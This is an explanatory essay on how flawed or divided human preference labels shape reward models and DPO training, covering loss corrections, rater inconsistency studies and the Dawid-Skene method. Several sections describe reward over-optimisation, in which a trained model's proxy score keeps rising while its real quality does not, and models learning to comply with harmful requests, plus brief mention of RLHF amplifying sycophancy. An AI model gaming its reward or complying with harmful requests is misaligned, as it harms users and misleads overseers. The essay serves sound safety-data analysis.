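$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon B\big]\,\ell(m) + \big[\varepsilon A + (1-\varepsilon)B\big]\,\ell(-m)$$

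For this to equal $\ell(m)$, the first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives

$$A = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad B = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

so the corrected loss for a pair with recorded margin $\tilde m$ is

$$\hat\ell(\tilde m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\tilde m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\tilde m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a margin of 2.20 and a flip rate of 20%, a correct label contributes −0.627 to the corrected loss and a flipped label contributes 3.035. At that flip rate there are four correct labels for every flipped one, so the average is 0.105, the same as a correct label contributes to the ordinary DPO loss. The same correction works for a reward model, with the difference between its two scores in place of DPO's margin.

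The corrected loss is unbiased if the probability of a flip is the same for every label, whatever the pair contains, is below one half, and is known to the developer. The formula divides by zero when the probability is one half.

The correction did well in a simple test, in which Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. The corrected loss gave an average reward of 0.99, the same as with clean labels, while ordinary DPO gave 0.88. But *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* found no benefit on HH-RLHF with 40% of the labels flipped, where the result was 79.7% with the correction and 79.6% without it.

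A possible reason is the subtracted second term, which makes the corrected loss for a single label fall without limit as the margin grows. Conflicting labels on similar pairs normally limit the margin, but a large model can memorise individual pairs, including mislabelled ones. Conservative DPO, an older alternative, adds the second term instead of subtracting it. This keeps the margins small but makes the loss biased.

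### Why the correction leaves the reversal in place

In the example of 100,000 pairs with 800 votes against correct refusals, a developer who knows the overall error rate would set $\varepsilon$ to 0.8%. For a group of similar pairs in which a share $q$ of the labels favours one answer, the corrected loss behaves like ordinary DPO on a different share:

$$\hat p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

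For the refusals, $q$ is 20%, so the corrected share is $(0.2-0.008)/0.984$, or 19.5%, and the model still learns to comply. Other groups move away from an even split too:

| Labels that favour an answer | Share after correction |
|---|---|
| 20% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90.7% |
| 100% | 100.8% |

(The last figure is impossible as a share, and it corresponds to a margin that grows without limit.) No other value of $\varepsilon$ below one half would help, because the formula only moves a group's share further from 50%, never to the other side.

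A correction for directional error needs separate rates for the group. Let $a$ be the chance that a label which should favour refusing favours complying instead, and $b$ the chance of the opposite mistake. The share that should favour refusing is then

$$p = \frac{q-b}{1-a-b}$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0, which gives $0.2/0.2$, or 100%, as it should.

As with Docta's error rates, the developer can't work out $a$ and $b$ from the votes alone. They also need a way to recognise requests that call for a refusal, and a sample of those requests that people have labelled according to the policy.

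Even then, the formula is sensitive to sampling error. If reviewers check 50 of the 1,000 pairs and find 40 wrong labels, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, which would put $p$ anywhere from 65% to more than 200%. With so few correct votes to scale up, it is safer to relabel the whole group, which is only 1% of the data. Movva and colleagues did a rougher version of this when they flipped labels on Arena.

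Recent work increasingly recognises that noise isn't uniform, but much of it is still inadequate for safety labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, while most methods for noisy labels assume fixed rates. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) attributes noise partly to social biases but describes it with a single rate below one half, even though such biases are unlikely to affect every subject equally.

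*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each pair separately as correctly labelled, flipped or a tie, based on the margin of the model being trained, adjusted against its reference copy. This can work when errors are scattered, but like Docta, the method could treat the 200 correct votes for refusing as flipped.

### From the reward model to the trained model

Suppose the reward model has learned the reversed margin from the example, −1.39, on requests that call for a refusal. Before reinforcement learning, the language model complies with 5% of them. As with DPO, the effect of training depends on the drift penalty $\beta$. At the best solution, training multiplies the odds of complying by $e^{1.39/\beta}$:

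| $\beta$ | Odds of complying multiplied by | Harmful requests with which the model complies |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 256 | 93% |
| 0.1 | about 1 million | over 99.9% |

Real training usually stops earlier, but the table shows why the two kinds of error affect optimisation so differently. Uniform noise shrinks the margin, but the result depends on the margin divided by $\beta$, so a developer can make up for much of the loss by lowering $\beta$. If the errors reverse the margin, lowering $\beta$ makes the model worse.

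Repeated training can have the same effect. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) trained a Llama model on HH-RLHF in several rounds of DPO. Its win rate rose from 58.2% after the first round to 63.9% in later ones with clean labels, but fell from 49.2% to 42.8% with a noise ratio of 0.7. If that ratio is the share of flipped labels, most of the labels were wrong, much as they are among the refusals, and each round trained the model further towards the worse responses.

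The average margin between two kinds of answer doesn't always predict which kind the model moves towards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias among annotators becomes a bias in the reward. Under weak optimisation, the model moves towards the kind with the higher average score. Under strong optimisation, the few highest-scoring answers matter more, and they can move the model towards the other kind.

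The same can happen with refusals. In an invented case, the reward model gives every refusal a score of 0. Compliant answers score −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so about 16% of them score higher than a refusal. If half of the language model's answers comply and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 64, that answer is compliant 99.5% of the time. Comparing average scores would not reveal this, because refusals do score higher on average.

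A developer who watches the reward model's score during training sees steady progress whether or not the model learned from flawed labels. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to HH-RLHF prompts and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half of the training labels flipped, the picks were no better than random ones. But the flawed model's own score for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of four.

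DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that related forms of over-optimisation also appear in methods that train directly on preferences, as DPO does.

A reversal can also have no effect for a long time. If the affected requests make up one in 100,000 of the prompts for reinforcement learning, a run with 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none. The language model then never receives the reversed reward and may go on refusing, unless training on similar prompts changes its behaviour. A safety test with 1,000 prompts drawn from the same mixture would almost certainly miss the problem too. But the fault remains in the reward model and can take effect when the developer reuses it with different prompts or uses it to choose between answers in a finished product.

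Ordinary traffic is therefore a poor test of a reward model, just as bare harmful requests were a poor test of OLMo 2. A developer can look for hidden reversals by writing requests that the policy requires a model to refuse, in many forms, and sampling many answers to each. The developer can then read the answers that the reward model scores highest, since training will make them more common.

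## Repeated ratings: telling errors from disagreement

A developer can't work out the error rate on refusals from a single vote per pair. Suppose that 60% of votes on a group of similar requests favour refusing. Very different groups of raters could produce that figure:

| Raters | Votes for refusing | Same answer when asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% firmly prefer refusing, 40% firmly prefer complying | 60% | 100% |
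| Nobody has a firm view, and each picks the refusal with a 60% chance | 60% | 52% |
| 60% know the policy, 40% have misunderstood it in the same way | 60% | 100% |

The 52% is the chance that two votes match, either both for refusing (0.6²) or both for complying (0.4²). Collecting several votes on each pair shows that opinion is divided, but it can't distinguish the three cases because the split is 60 to 40 in each. Asking the same person twice identifies raters with no firm view. The developer still needs the labelling policy to tell a sincere disagreement from a stable misunderstanding.

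### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't record a preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many respondents had no opinion but answered anyway.

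The team looked for similar behaviour in two datasets. In PRISM, users talked with language models and scored their answers on a scale up to 100. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The prompts run from harmless to clearly dangerous, with most in between.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases along a spectrum, from labels that carry no information about a person's values to labels that carry a good deal:

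| Type | Meaning | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out or count less |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way |
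| Measurement artefact | The score reflects confusion or inattention | 4 | An answer that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, here one that hasn't settled | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

These cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is, because the team doesn't say how many repeated answers people scored consistently. It does report that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM, or 20%, had scores at least 15 points apart. But in about half of those 136, only the prompts matched, so the rater may have had good reason to score the answers differently.

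The sorting also depends on how the researchers read the text. They classified the greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly observe the rater's state of mind.

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the team compared prompts that made much the same request in different words. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs that the team considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One of those pairs is debatable, because both prompts ask how to find weaknesses in an app but only one adds "without exploiting them".

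### Did the filter remove errors or a point of view?

The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority harm judgement on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts the average rating by over 13 points, but its detailed results support smaller effects.

The 13.19 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

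For the majority judgements, the team repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the result on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. Drawing from a random half would also have changed some close votes, but the team doesn't report that comparison.

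The way the filter measures inconsistency is a bigger problem, because it uses neither repeated nor reworded prompts. The team grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

where the random sets contain as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated prompts. The team reads this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and a careful rater should score them differently.

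Suppose two raters use only the scores 0 and 100, and each follows a fixed rule. The strict rater gives 100 to 60% of all prompts, including all ten on self-harm. The lenient rater gives 100 to the most dangerous 20%, including four of those ten. The strict rater's scores don't vary within the self-harm theme, so her ratio is 0. The lenient rater's ratio is about 1.7, even though he applies his rule consistently.

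This may partly explain why inconsistent raters were much more lenient (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that unstable judgements bias the average towards permissiveness, but it could equally mean that the filter removes people with a higher threshold for harm.

Age, education, politics and the other traits that the team tested predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter didn't remove an obvious demographic group. But people of different ages and politics can share a view of harm, and Li and colleagues had told raters to apply their own values, so a lenient rating didn't break the instructions. A fairer test would show people identical prompts weeks apart and remove only those who contradict themselves. If the remaining raters were still as lenient on average, the original filter would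 have removed people who held a particular view of harm.

### When 104 raters disagree with the expert

Careless mistakes should largely cancel out when enough people rate the same text. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The team recruited for a balance of age and ethnic groups. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe.

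A trust and safety expert also labelled every conversation, and a panel of five experts checked the labels. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert's on 34% of the conversations. In 30% (about 105 conversations), the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4% (about 14).

With so many votes on each conversation, individual slips can't explain such a lopsided gap. The raters must have shared something, perhaps a narrower idea of safety or a misunderstanding of the questions. Some of the gap may also come from rules that few outsiders would consider safety rules, such as the one against promoting brands. Judged against the company's policy, the crowd's majority vote would have erred consistently in one direction however many raters the company hired.

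The average also hides differences between groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

Most projects use three to five raters, so the label can depend on who they happen to hire. If those percentages held in larger groups, a majority of five White raters would call the conversation unsafe 25% of the time, and a majority of five Black raters 84% of the time. Homan and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate the point. Across the full data, they found that ethnicity and gender mattered strongly in combination, which comparing one trait at a time can miss.

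Even this dataset may understate disagreement. Homan and colleagues say that researchers suspected raters who disagreed with others unusually often, worked too fast or gave the same answer throughout. The researchers inspected these raters' answers before removing anyone, but sincere dissenters were still more likely than others to be checked. Aroyo and colleagues concede that they can't yet distinguish sincere beliefs from mistakes and the effects of badly designed questions.

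### How split votes disappear in a reward model

Raters also disagree about preference pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes for two datasets whose votes had been public only in combined form. In MultiPref, where four people rated each pair, they disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each pair, they disagreed in 24%.

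The team read samples of these pairs and found that most disagreements came from matters such as length, formatting or a vague prompt. Refusals were another source. In MultiPref, 5% of the disagreements were over a refusal paired with an answer that complied, and 20% were over two refusals. Raters can therefore agree that the model should refuse but disagree about whether it should lecture, explain or suggest professional help.

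Developers usually keep only the majority's choice. This discards the split, and the reward model learns a stronger preference as the number of voters per pair grows, even if public opinion stays the same. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer refusing. If the developer trains on every vote, the reward model's best margin for refusing is $\ln(60/40)$, or 0.41. If the label is the majority of five votes, 68% of labels favour refusing and the margin rises to 0.77. With 101 voters per pair, about 98% of labels favour refusing and the margin is about 3.9.

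Training on every vote didn't solve the problem in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models still scored the two answers in a pair nearly as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed, probably because the models hadn't learned to recognise which pairs would divide people. One model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores put the answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed and 1.34 when they strongly disagreed.

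The team's alternative gives each answer a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that represents how much people differ about it. It then ranks pairs by

$$|\mu_A-\mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the spread gets. A low value means that people are likely to split. Given one strongly divided pair and one agreed pair from MultiPref, this model identified the divided one 61.5% of the time. An ordinary reward model managed 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The new model was just as good at predicting which answer people chose, so the extra information cost nothing in accuracy, but 61.5% is too low for anyone to rely on it to sort safety labels.

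An LLM judge doesn't preserve the split either. On MultiPref pairs where people disagreed over refusing a provocative prompt, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. (Pasch's judges also preferred ordinary answers to refusals, only less strongly than Arena's voters did.)

### Known-answer questions, expert checks and repeats

Known-answer questions, which Scale AI used to screen OpenAI's annotators in 2019, test a rater only on the kinds of pair they include.

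Suppose a rater always picks the answer that does what the user asked. On a test of 50 ordinary requests with one clearly better answer, she could get full marks. If the test is instead a random sample from data in which 1% of pairs contain a correct refusal, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 pairs contains one. Adding a few such pairs won't help if the developer looks only at the total, because she would still score 95% on a test of 95 ordinary pairs and five with correct refusals.

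The test therefore needs correct refusals with a separate pass mark. Ten of them, with a pass mark of eight, are enough to catch a serious problem. A rater who votes against 80% of correct refusals has less than one chance in 10,000 of passing, while a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. The test also needs unnecessary refusals, or a rater who always prefers refusing will pass. The policy should give a clear answer to every question, or the test will penalise raters for a reasonable interpretation.

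Expert checks cover ordinary work as well as prepared questions. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025) note that two careful people can prefer different answers, so a rater who disagrees with an expert isn't necessarily careless. They propose checking whether raters agree with themselves, and model a careless judgement as a coin toss.

That model makes the difference easy to calculate. Let $\eta$ be the share of pairs that a rater considers carefully, and $q$ the share on which her considered view matches the expert's. If her considered views don't change, then

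$$\text{agreement with the expert} = \eta q + \frac{1-\eta}{2}, \qquad \text{agreement with herself} = \frac{1+\eta^2}{2}$$

| Rater | Agrees with the expert | Agrees with herself |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful, different view on a quarter of pairs | 75% | 100% |
| Same views as the expert, careless half the time | 75% | 62.5% |

The developer can distinguish these two raters by their answers to repeated questions, but not by the expert check. For safety labels, the policy determines the right answer, so both raters' violations are errors, even those that were carefully considered. The repeats help the developer choose a remedy. The first rater needs clearer instructions or more training, and the second needs to slow down or stop rating.

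However, consistency alone is a poor target. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice each time a pair is repeated, and a bonus for consistency would reward her for it.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't just remember their answers. In their example, 500 repeats add only $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to detect random clicking but not much more. A rater whose true consistency is 80% could easily score from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats.

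### Dawid-Skene: estimating errors and labels together

With several votes per pair, a developer can also estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing the right answers. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label and that, given this label, raters make their mistakes independently.

1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a first guess at the true label.
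2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing her votes with the guesses, separately for pairs where refusing seems right and pairs where complying does.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

For the third step, let $v_j$ be rater $j$'s vote. The odds that refusing is right are

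$$\frac{P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{comply} \mid \text{votes})} = \frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{comply})}\prod_j \frac{P(v_j \mid \text{refuse})}{P(v_j \mid \text{comply})}$$

Suppose Ana is right 95% of the time, while Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ana votes for a refusal and the other two vote for complying. The majority label is "comply". If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds for refusing are

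$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 8.4$$

so refusing has an 89% chance of being right. Over many pairs, the majority of these three raters is right 82% of the time, which is worse than asking Ana alone.

The method can identify Ana as the reliable rater from how often the raters agree. If both labels are equally common and the raters' mistakes are independent, Ana agrees with each of the others on 59% of pairs, but Ben and Carl agree with each other on only 52%. If all three raters do better than chance, Ana must be much more accurate than the other two to produce this pattern.

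A shared bias breaks the assumption that raters make mistakes independently. Now suppose all three are right on 95% of ordinary pairs, which make up nearly all the data, but Ben and Carl both believe that a good answer always does what the user asks. The method gives all three the same high reliability. When Ana votes for a correct refusal and the others vote against it, the odds in favour of the refusal are $19 \times (1/19)^2$, or 1 to 19, so the method assigns the unsafe label a probability of 95%. Two more raters with the same belief would raise that to over 99.9%.

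Estimating separate error rates for refusals doesn't fix this if most raters share the belief. The method would then attribute the mistakes on refusals to Ana, for the same reason that Docta would flag the correct minority. The method needs some pairs whose true labels come from outside the vote. The developer can use known-answer questions where the refusal is correct, if they fix those labels in the calculation and estimate error rates on refusals separately.

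Dawid-Skene also handles sincere disagreement poorly, because it assumes that each item has one true label. In the lynching example, it would treat the Black raters as less reliable if they were a small minority of the pool and often saw dangers that the others missed.

### One policy or many views

One reason to label by a single written policy is that a model has to respond somehow when a user asks for covert spyware, and a 60–40 split among raters doesn't settle how. A policy also lets outsiders criticise the rule and stops the label from depending on who was working that day. The DICES comparison also shows that a large crowd can consistently miss what is unsafe under a company's own rules.

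But if a policy is wrong, labels that follow it perfectly will all be wrong in the same way. The people who wrote it may not have considered how a reference to lynching sounds to a Black user. For this reason, Aroyo, Li, Zhang and their colleagues want datasets to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it out. Li and colleagues also found that AI safety models predicted people's harm ratings better when the models were adapted to each person.

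Individual votes are a more useful record of disagreement than an averaged label for each demographic group, because a rater's background is a poor guide to how they will rate a particular request. In PluriHarms, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the model allowed traits to combine. The content of the prompt explained 27%.

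There is also no neutral way to turn many views into one behaviour. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing whenever anyone considers complying unsafe. Under this policy, a model would refuse more often as its developer consulted more people. If each rater objects to a harmless answer 5% of the time, at least one of five raters will object 23% of the time, and at least one of 104 raters, the number in DICES, will object over 99% of the time.

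The two positions conflict less if the developer uses the votes and the policy for different purposes. It can store every vote with an anonymous rater number, use split votes to find where the policy is unclear or mistaken, and then train on labels that follow the revised policy. A vote that breaks a clear rule is an error even if most raters cast it. But when careful raters split evenly, as they might over the parent who wants to read a child's messages, somebody has to settle the question, write down the reason, and have those pairs labelled again.
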